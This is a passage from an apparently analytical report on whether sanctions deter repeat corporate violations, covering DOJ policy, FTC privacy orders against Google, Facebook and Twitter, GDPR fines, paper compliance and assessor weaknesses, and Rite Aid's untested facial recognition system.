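The finding about combinations fits the evidence that workplace inspections worked better with penalties. Schell-Busey and colleagues liken a mixture of measures to "responsive regulation", a strategy associated with the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite, in which a regulator starts with persuasion and moves to tougher measures if that fails. In a comment on the paper in the same issue, Braithwaite also favors mixtures and argues for studying them with several research methods. Using several methods is sensible, because an average over 58 studies gives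 little guidance on when a regulator should switch from one measure to the next.

### How US prosecutors treat a company's record now

In March 2026 the Justice Department adopted its first corporate enforcement policy for the whole department, replacing a May 2025 version (Paul Weiss, *DOJ releases first ever department wide corporate enforcement policy*, 2026). Prosecutors will decline to prosecute a company that promptly reports its own misconduct, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances, which can include a criminal record.

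Under the new policy, prosecutors consider more of that record. The old policy covered criminal judgments and settlements from the past five years that involved similar misconduct. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, the new one covers any from the past five years, apparently regardless of subject, and some older ones. Cleary Gottlieb calls this stricter, while DLA Piper's *DOJ announces its first department wide corporate enforcement policy* (2026) describes the wording as only slightly modified.

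The change should strengthen deterrence somewhat, since a company with a recent settlement now has more to lose from a second offense of any kind. But because the policy encourages self-reporting by promising leniency, a company that has lost that promise has less reason to report itself. Recorded repeat offenses might then fall because companies report fewer of them.

The sentencing guidelines recommend higher fines for companies with earlier convictions but ignore earlier deferred and non-prosecution agreements, according to Bloomberg Government's *Close the Sentencing Guideline Gap for Corporate Convictions*. A company with three such agreements could be sentenced as if it had a clean record. This may affect fewer companies than it once did, because prosecutors now rely more on guilty pleas. Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2024 Year-End Update* counts 75 guilty pleas and 22 deferred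 or non-prosecution agreements in 2024. But in Shirley's data, the larger companies tended to get agreements, and they are the most likely to face another case.

Prosecutors' priorities are also changing. Law360's *DOJ Outlines New Corporate Fraud Enforcement Priorities* reports that the department told prosecutors in an October 2026 memo to "place great weight" on whether a corporate fraud case involves government programs, national security or immigration offenses. On December 3, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for judging compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for AI.

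Companies have less reason to avoid a second penalty if they think a future administration might cancel the first. In October 2026, Public Citizen's *Trump Cancels Enforcement Against Corporate Criminal Defendants* reported that the Trump administration had canceled enforcement actions it had inherited against 205 corporations.

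## Second violations under privacy orders and data protection fines

US prosecutors have seldom punished companies for breaking a deferred prosecution agreement, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices consumer privacy in the US, depends on punishing breaches of its orders. It generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. Instead it negotiates a consent order, usually for 20 years, and can seek a civil penalty if the company breaks it. These penalties can run to billions of dollars.

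Three of the largest technology companies have reached that second stage.

| Company | First order | Conduct in the second case | Second case | Penalty | Share of previous year's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | October 2011 | 2011–2012 | August 2012 | $22.5 million | 0.06% |
| Facebook | July 2012 | 2012–2019 | July 2019 | $5 billion | 9% |
| Twitter | March 2011 | 2013–2019 | May 2022 | $150 million | 3% |

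### Google

In 2010 Google launched Buzz, a social network inside its email service, and used people's email contacts to set it up. The FTC alleged that this broke Google's privacy promises. The FTC's 2011 order barred Google from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required it to get users' consent before sharing their data with others in new ways. Google also had to run a privacy program and have an outside assessor check it every two years.

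Ten months later Google agreed to pay $22.5 million, without admitting liability. The FTC alleged that Google had told users of Apple's Safari browser that the default settings would block its tracking cookies, and had then bypassed those settings. The alleged violation involved the same ban on misrepresentation but a different product. The tracking took place in 2011 and 2012, so the order had little time to change anything before then. The penalty was also equal to only about five hours of Google's revenue.

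The FTC doesn't appear to have alleged another breach of its order against Google, which runs into the 2030s, but Google has faced other privacy cases. It paid $170 million in 2019 over children's data on YouTube, under a separate law, and agreed in 2025 to pay Texas $1.375 billion over location tracking and other practices. Whether Google is a two-time or a four-time offender depends on how broadly one defines the underlying weakness.

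### Facebook

The 2012 case was about Facebook, now Meta, telling users they could limit who saw their information when outside app developers could still get it, according to the FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* (2023). The 2012 order banned such misrepresentations, required consent before Facebook shared data beyond a user's settings, and required a privacy program with independent assessments.

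In 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had violated the order by misleading users about their privacy controls and about what outside developers could see, and by failing to run an adequate privacy program. It also alleged that Facebook had used phone numbers collected for a security feature to target advertising. The allegation about developers is about as close to an exact repeat as any in these cases, because it involves the same rule, the same kind of recipient and the same missing control.

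Facebook paid $5 billion, and a revised order took effect in April 2020. The order required the company to review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launch, supervise developers more closely and report incidents affecting 500 or more users.

In May 2023 the FTC alleged further breaches of two kinds, only one of which provides much evidence about whether the $5 billion penalty worked.

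The first group is conduct that mostly predates the 2020 order. Facebook had promised to cut off an app's access to a user's data if the user hadn't opened the app for 90 days, but some apps kept receiving data from April 2018 until June 2020. Only the last two months of this period came under the 2020 order. In Messenger Kids, a chat app for children under 13, coding errors let some children talk to people their parents hadn't approved. The last of these errors ended in July 2019, the month Facebook agreed to the settlement. Both allegations are evidence that the 2012 order failed, but weak evidence about whether the 2020 order worked.

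The second group came from the independent assessor, the consulting firm Protiviti. In its first report, which covered October 2020 to April 2021, Protiviti found the foundations of the privacy program in place, but with gaps that needed "substantial additional work". The FTC redacted most of the details from the public version. According to the FTC, the problems with outside developers were especially significant because they lay in the areas that had led to the earlier case. But a large company could plausibly have many gaps in the first six months of a program and close them later, so a second or third assessment would be a better test.

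The FTC proposed to bar Meta from making money from data about under-18s, and to stop it launching anything new until the assessor confirmed that the privacy program had no material gaps. More than three years later, it has not imposed either measure:

- In January 2025 the FTC rejected Meta's objections to reopening the order. Ferguson (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, concurred in the decision and now chairs the agency.
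- In May 2025 an appeals court revived Meta's lawsuit against the reopening. Meta argues that only a federal court can change the settlement, and the trial judge had ruled that he had no jurisdiction, according to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*.
- In April 2026 the government asked the trial judge to reject Meta's renewed motion, MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026) reports.
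- In November 2026 Meta's lawyer was still arguing the point, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

A sanction this slow weakens deterrence even if the FTC eventually wins, because managers discount a penalty that may arrive after they have left.

Meanwhile, Meta's earlier conduct keeps producing new penalties. Smalley (2026), in *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling*, reports that in October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over what Facebook told users about its data practices. The case grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, made public in 2018, in which a political consulting firm obtained data on as many as 87 million users. A jury had found 43 million violations of state law, and the judge cut the initial award from $220 billion. Meta plans to appeal. The FTC's $5 billion settlement had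 already covered much of the same conduct, so a list of enforcement actions against Meta would count one failure several times.

### Twitter

In 2009 hackers got administrative control of Twitter and sent messages from other people's accounts, including Barack Obama's. The FTC alleged that Twitter had inadequate security and had misled users about it. The FTC's 2011 order required an information security program with assessments every two years, and barred Twitter from misrepresenting how it protected nonpublic user information.

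In the 2022 case, Twitter had used phone numbers and email addresses to target ads after users provided them to secure their accounts. The FTC said this affected more than 140 million people. Like Google, Twitter breached its order's ban on misrepresentation through conduct different from what had led to the order. The FTC had criticized Facebook for the same practice in July 2019. Twitter disclosed its own use that October, so the Facebook case may have prompted it to check its own practices, though the timing alone can't establish that.

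In July 2020 hackers tricked Twitter employees over the phone, got into internal tools and took over prominent accounts, including Obama's, which had also been hijacked in 2009. This was a much closer repeat of the 2009 failure than the violation the FTC charged in its 2022 complaint, which left the hack out. Anyone counting penalties would record a second violation at Twitter but miss the 2020 hack.

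The company, now X, wants the order to end. In X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026), it argues that everyone responsible for the failures has left, and that its assessor found no material noncompliance between May 2023 and May 2025. It also cites a California appeals court, which held in January 2026 that Twitter's privacy policy had disclosed the use of contact details for advertising. (The state's supreme court has since agreed to review the case, on a narrower question.)

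The argument about departed staff also counts against X, because the people who left were responsible for compliance as well as for its failures. By X's own account, its chief privacy officer, chief information security officer and chief compliance officer all resigned within two weeks of Elon Musk's takeover in October 2022. X also complains of costs of nearly $17 million since 2022, but that is roughly $4 million a year, which is small next to a $150 million penalty.

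In June, the FTC (2026) asked for public comment on the petition, and it does not appear to have decided yet. EPIC (2026), a privacy advocacy group, opposed the petition with 14 other organizations. A group of senators also opposed it, warning in a letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026) that any company could escape oversight by changing its name.

Their concern applies beyond X, because escalation works only if the regulator keeps the first sanction in place. TikTok settled with the FTC over children's data in 2019, and the government sued it again in 2024 under the same law. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) reports that the proposed $400 million deal would also have wiped out the 2019 settlement, the record that made the later case a repeat. A judge refused to approve the deal in September.

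### Counting repeat offenders in Europe

European authorities can fine a company for a first breach of the General Data Protection Regulation, up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. They have issued thousands of these fines, which in principle should allow much better statistics than a handful of American cases.

The law firm CMS keeps the best-known public list of GDPR fines. Its *GDPR Enforcement Tracker Report* (2026) covers 3,062 fines from 2018 to March 1, 2026. Of these, 2,685 have a known amount, date and recipient, and they total about €6.11 billion. CMS analyzes the fines by sector and country but does not report how many organizations were fined more than once.

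Counting the names in the list would give an unreliable result. CMS believes the real number of cases is significantly higher, because countries differ in what they publish and some treat publication as a separate sanction. Spain has had the most published fines for seven years running, partly because it publishes so much. Ruohonen and Hjerppe (2020) had already noted in *The GDPR Enforcement Fines at Glance* that the EU had no common database of fines and that German decisions were probably underrepresented.

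Missing fines distort a repeat rate more than they distort a total count. Suppose authorities fine 1,000 organizations, 200 of them twice, so the true repeat rate is 20%. If they publish half of all fines at random, 400 of the 800 one-time offenders appear on the public list. Of the 200 repeat offenders, 50 appear twice, 100 appear once and 50 don't appear at all. The apparent repeat rate is 50 out of 550, or 9%. If authorities are more likely to publish cases against known offenders, the apparent rate can instead be too high.

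Counting entries can also overstate the number of offenses. Ruohonen and Hjerppe found that some cases in the law firm's archive referred to the same decision, and merged them. A researcher who did not merge them could mistake one decision for two offenses.

Timing also makes repeat violations hard to identify here, as it did with HSBC. The Irish regulator issued eleven decisions with fines against Meta companies from September 2021 to December 2024, worth about €2.85 billion. All eleven concerned practices or incidents that began before the first of those fines, many of them in 2018 and 2019. Some of the practices continued afterward, which may count as failing to fix a problem, but the decisions provide almost no evidence about whether the first fine deterred new violations. The number of repeat fines also depends on whether the two against WhatsApp's Irish company are counted together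 with the nine against Meta's.

### Telecoms companies and banks

Hodge (2024), writing in the trade publication *Compliance Week*, observed that telecoms companies and banks in Europe seemed to be fined routinely, and that some companies had received several fines, even dozens, for what looked like the same breach, often from the same authority. For example, Spain's authority fined Vodafone's Spanish subsidiary €8.15 million in 2021, after a long run of smaller penalties and 191 complaints about its marketing.

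These companies may be careless, but they also have millions of customers, any of whom can complain. If every company mishandled one customer in 100,000 badly enough to be fined, a telecoms company with 10 million customers would receive 100 fines, while a local gym with 1,000 customers would almost certainly receive none. Fines per customer would be a fairer measure, but would still favor companies whose customers don't know how to complain.

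The small fines also resemble a routine business expense. If an authority treats each complaint as a separate case, the company can pay each fine without anyone examining the process that produces them all. The 2021 Vodafone decision instead covered the whole marketing system, including the contractors who made the calls.

French decisions about Google's cookies, made under France's cookie rules rather than the General Data Protection Regulation, are a better test of what a specific sanction can do. The French regulator CNIL fined Google €100 million in December 2020 for placing advertising cookies without consent, and €150 million a year later for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept. It threatened a further €100,000 a day if Google didn't fix the second problem within three months. Google announced a "reject all" button for Europe in April 2022. In September 2025 CNIL fined Google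 another €325 million, for inserting advertisements in Gmail and for setting cookies when people created accounts, and cited the earlier fines as a sign of negligence.

Google changed the specific practice that CNIL had described, under a deadline and a daily penalty, and then broke related rules. One company's case proves little by itself, but it fits the economic theory, because the daily penalty made each day of delay expensive.

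### Does a data protection fine prevent the next breach?

No published study appears to credibly estimate how a data protection fine affects the fined organization's later breaches. The strongest causal evidence on whether enforcement deters the organizations it targets therefore still comes from studies of factories and workplaces.

American health data looks like the best source for such a study. Hospitals, insurers and their contractors must report every breach of health records affecting 500 or more people, and the Department of Health and Human Services publishes the reports with the organizations' names. Like the paper mills' discharge reports, these appear whether or not the regulator punishes anyone. Organizations have filed more than 700 a year in recent years.

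Penalties under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, are rare. By the end of October 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services had received about 374,000 complaints and had reached a settlement or imposed a penalty in 152 cases, about one for every 2,500 complaints. That is too few for a reliable study of whether penalties prevent repeat violations. The department also pursues the worst cases, so penalized organizations are hard to compare with others. A reported breach is also not always a violation, because a careful hospital can still be hacked.

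Individual cases show what can happen after a mild first response. After the University of Rochester Medical Center lost an unencrypted flash drive, the department investigated in 2010 and gave the center technical assistance. The center kept using unencrypted devices even though its own analysis had identified them as a high risk. It reported another lost flash drive in 2013 and a stolen laptop in 2017, and paid $3 million in 2019. Technical assistance isn't a formal enforcement action, so the center would be a first offender in a strict count.

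In June 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection authority, began a two-year trial in which it would mostly issue reprimands to public bodies and fine them only in the worst cases. A reprimand is a published finding that an organization broke the law, usually with recommendations. The commissioner reasoned that a fine on a hospital or council takes money from the public it serves without costing any manager or shareholder money.

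When the office did fine a public body, it cut the amount sharply. It fined the Police Service of Northern Ireland £750,000 instead of £5.6 million for accidentally publishing details of its entire workforce.

The office reviewed the trial in December 2024 and kept the approach. Central government departments told it that published reprimands were a deterrent, mainly because they damaged reputations, but many other public bodies knew little about the policy. The evidence of deterrence is therefore opinion. The policy applied to the whole public sector at once, and the office did not assign some bodies to fines and others to reprimands, so the trial was not a controlled experiment. Random assignment would have been easy to defend, since nobody knew which worked better.

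Warnings to American paper mills and OSHA's letters had weak results, which gives some reason to doubt that public reprimands prevent second violations. A reprimand is stronger than either because it names the organization, but most of the evidence that publicity works is about its effect on other firms that hear about it.

One British case also shows that a list of sanctions can miss serious violations. In December 2023 the Information Commissioner's Office fined the Ministry of Defence £350,000 because officials had exposed the email addresses of 265 Afghans in 2021, when they were seeking relocation to the UK. A far worse leak had already happened by the time of the fine. In February 2022 an official had sent out a spreadsheet with details of almost 19,000 applicants, which a court order kept secret until July 2025. The office took no formal action over this second leak, so it does not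 appear in the public list of penalties.

### Worse behaved or better watched?

Regulators can find violations more easily at a company under an order. Assessors examine its controls, it must report incidents that competitors can keep private, and the FTC can demand documents without going to court. The company also becomes a repeat offender if it makes a false statement about privacy for which another company would get only a first order.

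This explains part of the record, and probably most of it for telecoms companies. It could also apply to the gaps Protiviti found at Facebook, because nobody published a comparable assessment of a company without an order. An ordinary technology company might well have done worse.

Closer scrutiny doesn't fully explain repeat violations. The FTC found problems with outside developers at Facebook in 2012, 2019 and 2023, and fixing the first would have left the company less exposed to the others. The New Mexico judge found that senior executives knew Facebook couldn't keep its public promises. Closer scrutiny doesn't explain how the company acted on what it already knew. Meta disputes the ruling.

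An order also does not guarantee close monitoring. For about six years while under the 2011 order, Twitter used phone numbers collected for security in its advertising. The outside assessments required by the order had not stopped the practice, which Twitter itself disclosed.

Scrutiny of the company then rose sharply. By X's count, the FTC sent about fifteen demand letters in the roughly two years before the 2022 case, and more than two hundred in the three and a half years after Musk's takeover. X says some of these letters had more to do with its political content than with privacy. The FTC has not publicly alleged a breach of the 2022 order, which suggests that close scrutiny alone does not lead to another violation finding.

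Researchers could study cookie violations without relying on regulators to detect them, because software can visit thousands of websites and record whether each one sets tracking cookies before the visitor agrees. A study that scanned fined and unfined sites every month, starting before the fines, could measure whether the fined sites improved, whether their competitors did too, and how long any improvement lasted.

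## Paper compliance and real change inside an organization

An outside scan can show whether a website sets tracking cookies without asking, but most of what an FTC order requires happens inside the company, where regulators mainly see documents. This leaves room for paper compliance, in which a company adopts the required policies and documents without changing the underlying conduct.

Suppose an order requires lenders to test their AI scoring systems for discrimination before every update. One lender defies the order, releasing untested updates and filing nothing. Another tests in good faith but chooses bad tests that miss a real problem. A third complies only on paper, having someone fill in a test form after the update is live. The first lender is easy to spot because its files are empty, but the other two can have identical files.

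### From an order to a stack of documents

The FTC is too small to watch a company from day to day, so its orders require the company to set up a program. The company writes the program down, an outside assessor checks it, and the FTC reads the assessor's report. If the assessor relies on the company's own description, nobody in this chain has to look at what the company's engineers do.

The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020), which Facebook accepted after its second case, sets out the usual parts of a 20-year consent order in unusual detail. The last column of the table gives an invented example of how a company could meet each clause with paperwork alone.

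| Clause | What Facebook must do | Paper version |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | List the privacy risks in each area of its business every year, and again within 30 days of confirming an incident | A list that no product team reads |
| Safeguards | Control each material risk, and record the known alternatives it rejected and why | Good reasons for rejecting every stronger safeguard |
| Named staff | Appoint compliance officers whom only independent directors can remove | An officer who can't stop a launch |
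| Testing | Test the safeguards every year and after each incident | Tests that nothing could fail |
| Outside assessment | Hire an assessor for the first 180 days, then every two years for 20 years | An assessor who samples only paperwork |
| Reports to the regulator | Report any confirmed misuse of 500 or more users' data by an outside developer within 30 days | A company that looks for little misuse and so confirms little |

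If the government sues over a breach, the 20 years start again.

A few clauses in the FTC's order require a result instead of a process, so Facebook can't satisfy them with paperwork. When a user deletes something, Facebook must cut off outside developers' access to it on Facebook's servers within 30 days. It also may not target advertising with phone numbers it had already collected for account security. The order lets FTC staff pose as consumers without notice, so they could open an account, delete a photo and see whether an app can still get it.

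In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2019), Chopra, one of two FTC commissioners who voted against the Facebook settlement, argued that its process clauses outweigh its few firm rules. He compared the settlement to asking carmakers to write down the pros and cons of seatbelts and then decide whether to install them. For example, the order would require Facebook to document the risks of merging user data from Messenger, WhatsApp and Instagram, but not to reduce them.

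The 2020 order does fix one form of paper compliance, in which a company has a written policy but enforces it according to revenue. According to Chopra, internal documents showed that Facebook would let apps collect excessive data if they spent enough on advertising, and would cut off apps that spent less. The order requires Facebook to base enforcement only on the severity and impact of the violation, the developer's malice or past record, and the law.

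### What assessors tested, and what they didn't

In *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders*, Gray (2018) examined the public versions of the assessments that Google and Facebook obtained from the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) under their first FTC orders. When the FTC announced the orders, one official predicted that an audit might take six months, and another said auditors would make sure the companies kept the promises in their privacy policies.

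The public version of Google's first assessment is 22 pages long and covers all of the company's products together. PwC checked seven points, including whether Google had a written privacy program, staff to run it, a process for assessing risks and suitable contracts with other companies. It confirmed them with evidence such as a published privacy policy, training for some employees and a form for managers to complete when a privacy issue came up.

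Gray lists several things that the assessments don't appear to cover:

- where users' data goes inside the company and after it leaves
- whether users understood what they had agreed to
- whether the company kept privacy promises that it made outside its official policy, such as in videos
- known violations, including the tracking of Safari users, which took place during the period that Google's first assessment covered

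Gray saw only redacted copies, so PwC may have tested some of these things. But 22 pages is little space to describe tests of the data practices of a company as large as Google.

The main weakness was that the companies chose attestations, in which management makes claims about its own program and picks the criteria for judging them, and the assessor gives an opinion on whether the claims hold. Gray quotes a security expert who compares this to a high jumper who builds the bar and sets its height, with a judge who certifies only that the athlete cleared it. To explain how an assessment differs from an audit, another expert says that an assessor checks whether the company has a strong password policy, while an auditor tries to set a weak password.

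This matters for repeat failures because, as Gray notes, most FTC privacy cases start with something the company overlooked or didn't properly disclose. An assessor who starts from management's claims will rarely find what management missed.

### Stronger checks in later orders

The FTC started writing stricter orders in 2019. That June it settled with DealerBuilt, a maker of software for car dealers, after a hacker downloaded data on about 69,000 people. According to Millar and Marshall of the law firm Keller and Heckman, the FTC gained the right to approve the assessor every two years. The assessor must support its conclusions with independent sampling, employee interviews and document review. Orders against D-Link and Equifax the next month also gave the FTC a say over the assessor. Equifax must also spend at least $1 billion on data security over five years. Spending is harder to fake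 than a policy, although the company could still spend the money badly.

The 2020 Facebook order goes further. The assessor may not base any finding primarily on management's assertions. It must look for gaps, explain why its evidence is sufficient, and give the FTC its working papers within ten days of a request. It also meets the independent directors every quarter without management present.

These changes answer much of Gray's criticism, and there is some evidence that they helped. Chopra points out that PwC was assessing Facebook under the old order while the violations were going on. Protiviti's first report under the new order described gaps that needed substantial work. This is only one comparison, between different firms in different years, but it suggests that an assessor told to look for gaps will report them.

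The company still chooses and hires the assessor, although the FTC can reject its choice. Gray proposed that the FTC hire and direct assessors at the company's expense. The FTC has come close to this before. Its order against the supplements company Herbalife requires the compliance auditor to get the agency's approval for its work plan and budget, and lets the agency remove the auditor. In 2017 the FTC accused Upromise, a college savings service already under an order, of submitting assessments that were too narrow. The agency then required Upromise to get advance approval of its assessor and of the scope and design of its assessments.

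Milch and Bieler (2020), in *A New Decade and New Cybersecurity Orders at the FTC*, noted that the newest data security orders had dropped the requirement of "reasonable" security, and doubted that the replacement put the FTC on much firmer ground.

### How little the public learns about results

It is hard to say whether assessors and monitors prevent repeat failures, because few of their findings become public. The FTC heavily redacts the assessments it releases. Facebook's 2012 order required the company to submit its later assessments only if the FTC asked for them. The contracts that define an assessor's task are private too. Outside researchers therefore can't compare what assessors found at many companies with what later went wrong there.

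Shirley's study of criminal settlements found no clear additional benefit from an outside monitor. But prosecutors probably impose monitors on the companies they trust least, which could hide a real benefit. X's statement that its assessor found no material noncompliance in two years is also hard to interpret, because outsiders don't know how thoroughly the assessor looked.

Companies' own accounts are even weaker evidence. In April 2020, the month its new order took effect, Facebook said in *Final FTC Agreement Represents a New Level of Accountability for Privacy* (2020) that the agreement had "already brought fundamental changes" to the company. Protiviti's first report, which covered a period beginning six months later, was less favorable.

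### Learning from failure, and forgetting

Even a company that makes real changes may not keep them. Researchers have studied how organizations respond to serious failures, mostly in cases where no regulator was involved. These studies also matter for judging enforcement, because a regulator could take credit for lessons a company would have learned from the failure itself.

The best-known optimistic result comes from Madsen and Desai's *Failing to Learn?* (2010), which studied more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed. Organizations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than those that had not. strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure* reports that, a year later, organizations retained 89% of what they had learned from a failure but only 34% of what they had learned from a success. If those rates stayed constant,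 organizations would lose half of what they learned from a failure in about six years, and half of what they learned from a success in about eight months.

*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* gives a strong reason to doubt this kind of result. The standard method predicts whether attempt t fails from the number of earlier successes, S, and earlier failures, F:

$$\text{Failure}_t = \alpha + \beta_1 S_{t-1} + \beta_2 F_{t-1} + e_t$$

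The model can produce a negative β₂, which looks like learning from failure, even when nobody learns anything. Suppose every launch has the same 1% chance of failing. Between the third and fourth failures, F stays at 3 and S rises with each success, so the fourth failure comes when S is at its highest for that value of F. The same happens at every other value of F, so the model estimates that successes make failure more likely. Because the overall failure rate isn't rising, the model has to offset this with a negative β₂.

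In the paper's test on random data, the method produced statistically significant results about half the time, when the correct rate is 5%. The paper lists Madsen and Desai among the studies that use this method, but it did not reanalyze their data, and it notes that the details of each study may reduce the problem. The 89% figure is therefore unreliable but not disproved.

The paper then used a method without this flaw on about 112,000 US liver transplants from 1989 to 2011. If one patient died within a day of surgery, the next patient at the same hospital was about 0.7 percentage points more likely to die within a day, compared with a base rate of about 1.2%. Learning from the first death should have lowered that risk, although the estimate is imprecise. The test could also miss slower learning, because it covered at most the previous ten transplants, or about three months on average, and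 a thorough investigation of a death can take longer.

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) argue in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* that a serious error pushes an organization toward safety and away from goals such as efficiency and innovation. The effect weakens with time, the other goals return, and the organization makes new errors. They developed this theory from NASA's Challenger and Columbia space shuttle disasters and tested it on drug companies from 1997 to 2004. Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don’t some organizations learn?* reports that the study covered 146 companies, which ran larger clinical trials and published more articles on the results after a serious drug error. The larger trials and additional articles are signs of effort, but they don't show that the drugs became safer.

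Safety+Health's *Why do organizations repeat safety mistakes?* lists the study's reasons why organizations forget past mistakes, including staff turnover, reorganization, new leaders and complacency after a long period without incidents. A consent order counteracts some of these by requiring training and a new risk assessment every year, no matter who is in charge. But a yearly routine can become paper compliance. A team that took its first risk assessment seriously may simply copy it four years later, and the copy will look just as good on file.

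### Making executives answer for compliance

A company can more easily forget an order if no particular person is accountable for following it. FTC orders bind a company's officers and directors even when they don't name them, and Chopra cites cases in which officers paid penalties for breaching an order. Some orders also name individuals. In 2019 the FTC settled with James Grago, who ran the survey website ClixSense without forming a company, after hackers stole its users' data. As an article on JD Supra explains, the order covers every business Grago controls that collects personal data, so he can't escape it by starting a new company. He must also tell the FTC each year about all of his business interests.

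The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) settled all claims that Facebook, its officers or its directors had violated the 2012 order before June 12, 2019. Commissioner Rohit Chopra objected that the majority had not cited any deposition of Mark Zuckerberg or other officers, although the FTC routinely questions and charges the executives of small firms.

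Chopra also criticized the size of the penalty. In the 2012 Google case, the FTC collected $22.5 million after estimating that the company had gained at most $4 million. By the standard theory of deterrence, that penalty would deter a company that expected at least an 18% chance of getting caught. The majority gave no estimate of what Facebook had gained, so nobody could do the same calculation for its $5 billion penalty.

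The other dissenter, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, warned that the settlement wouldn't force accountability. MIT Technology Review's *Forget the fine, we should have taken Facebook to court* reports that Facebook's share price rose when news of the fine leaked. This suggests that investors had feared something worse, but not necessarily that they thought the fine was harmless.

Supporters of the settlement pointed to the new duties it placed on Zuckerberg. Wilson (2019), in *Prepared Remarks at FTC Facebook Press Conference*, called each an additional "speed bump" in his path. Zuckerberg must certify every quarter that the privacy program complies with the order, and the FTC said a false certification could subject him personally to civil and criminal penalties.

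This threat is weaker than it sounds because, under the 2020 order, the chief executive relies only on personal knowledge, statements from the staff who run the program, and summaries of reviews and incidents. If those statements and summaries show no problems, the chief executive can sign honestly even if the program is ineffective. Chopra contrasts this with the certification of financial accounts, where accounting standards define what "accurate" means.

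The certification might still help at lower levels. Employees who must put their names to a statement have a reason to raise problems first.

Chopra's dissent gives reasons to expect personal liability to work, but no data. Protiviti's first report can't be used to test this either, because it covered a period that ended in April, before the first quarterly certification period began. Under the order's terms, that period was July to September 2021.

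Liability can also backfire. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* quotes the business scholar Amy Edmondson, who asked executives how many of their organizations' failures were truly blameworthy. They usually said 2% to 5%, but admitted to treating 70% to 90% as blameworthy, and as a result many failures go unreported. Madsen and Desai also warn that scapegoating makes it harder to improve. *Driven to Distraction* argues that failures blamed on human error leave little attention for other problems. These concerns apply mainly to punishing people for failures. If executives face penalties only for hiding problems or refusing to look for them, those penalties give them no reason to keep quiet about an honest mistake.

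### Two lenders with the same files

Suppose two lenders, A and B, each come under an order for using an AI scoring system that they never tested for discrimination. Two years later, each has a list of risks, a named compliance officer, 120 signed reviews of new models, a yearly test report and a clean assessment. At A, reviewers examine each model before release and can block it. At B, an assistant fills in the forms from a template once the engineers have finished.

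Waiting for a repeat failure is a poor way to tell lenders A and B apart. Suppose A has a 10% chance of a breach each year and B has a 20% chance. The chance of five years without a breach is then 59% for A and 33% for B. A regulator who initially thought a lender was equally likely to be like A or like B should, after five clean years, raise the probability that it is like A to only 64%.

Counting reported incidents could point to the wrong lender, because Lender A looks for problems and will probably find and report more of them, at least at first.

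A better measure is the number of launches that reviewers delayed, changed or stopped. If they did so for none of the 120 launches, the reviews probably do nothing. This measure isn't conclusive, since A's engineers may have learned to fix problems before the review, and B could start recording trivial changes. The files may also omit the most useful cases. The 2020 Facebook order requires descriptions only of reviewed products that the company went on to launch, so there might be little record of a product that reviewers stopped.

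The regulator could also compare the date on each review with the software's release log. Engineers keep that log for their own purposes, so it is harder to fake than a form. If B's reviews are all dated after the release, or just before it, B is complying only on paper.

The most direct test is for an assessor to submit five models with known defects, such as a score that marks down applicants from certain neighborhoods, and count how many the reviewers catch. If A's reviewers catch 80% of such flaws and B's catch 10%, A has a 94% chance of catching at least three of the five, and B has less than a 1% chance. The regulator would learn far more from this in a week than from waiting five years. The assessor would have to make sure that no planted model reached a real applicant and that the reviewers didn't know which models were planted.

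One round of planted flaws can't distinguish paper compliance from honest failure. Lender C wants to comply but uses a bad test for discrimination, so it catches about 10% of the flaws, as does Lender B, which complies only on paper. To tell them apart, the assessor would have to show both lenders what they missed and return a few months later with new flaws. C should do much better the second time, while B will probably have added another form but improved little.

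The timing of the tests also matters. The first assessment of Facebook under the 2020 order covered the program's first 180 days, when the penalty was recent and everyone was paying attention. Lender A will look its best in that period. By the fifth year its reviewers may have left, and their replacements may be working from B's template. Planting flaws every year would show roughly when that happened.

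## What organizations sanctioned over AI did next

No regulator appears to have published the results of planted-flaw tests at an organization it sanctioned over AI. The evidence so far is a small set of case histories, several still in dispute. One company violated an earlier order after it started using AI, one has ignored most of its fines, and a few seem to have done what the regulator asked.

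### Rite Aid

Rite Aid was an American pharmacy chain with about 4,900 stores when the FTC first acted against it in July 2010. News reports had shown its pharmacies throwing prescription labels and job applications into open dumpsters. The settlement required an information security program and an independent audit every two years for 20 years, and barred misleading claims about security. Rite Aid also paid the health department $1 million. In a letter that November, the FTC (2010) said it believed the order would ensure reasonable procedures from then on.

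Two years later Rite Aid began installing AI-based facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC's (2023) federal court complaint, the company never tested the system's accuracy before using it, and its first vendor disclaimed all responsibility for false matches in their contract. Over five days, one stored photo set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores, including hundreds each in New York and Los Angeles. Another alert matched a Black woman to a photo that employees described as showing a white woman with blonde hair, and staff called the police. An internal presentation in favor of expanding the program listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

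Rite Aid stopped using facial recognition in 2020, and the FTC sued in December 2023. The settlement banned the technology in Rite Aid's stores for five years but included no fine. According to Progressive Grocer, Rite Aid said it fundamentally disagreed with the facial recognition allegations and described the program as a pilot in a limited number of stores. The FTC says the program operated in hundreds of stores.

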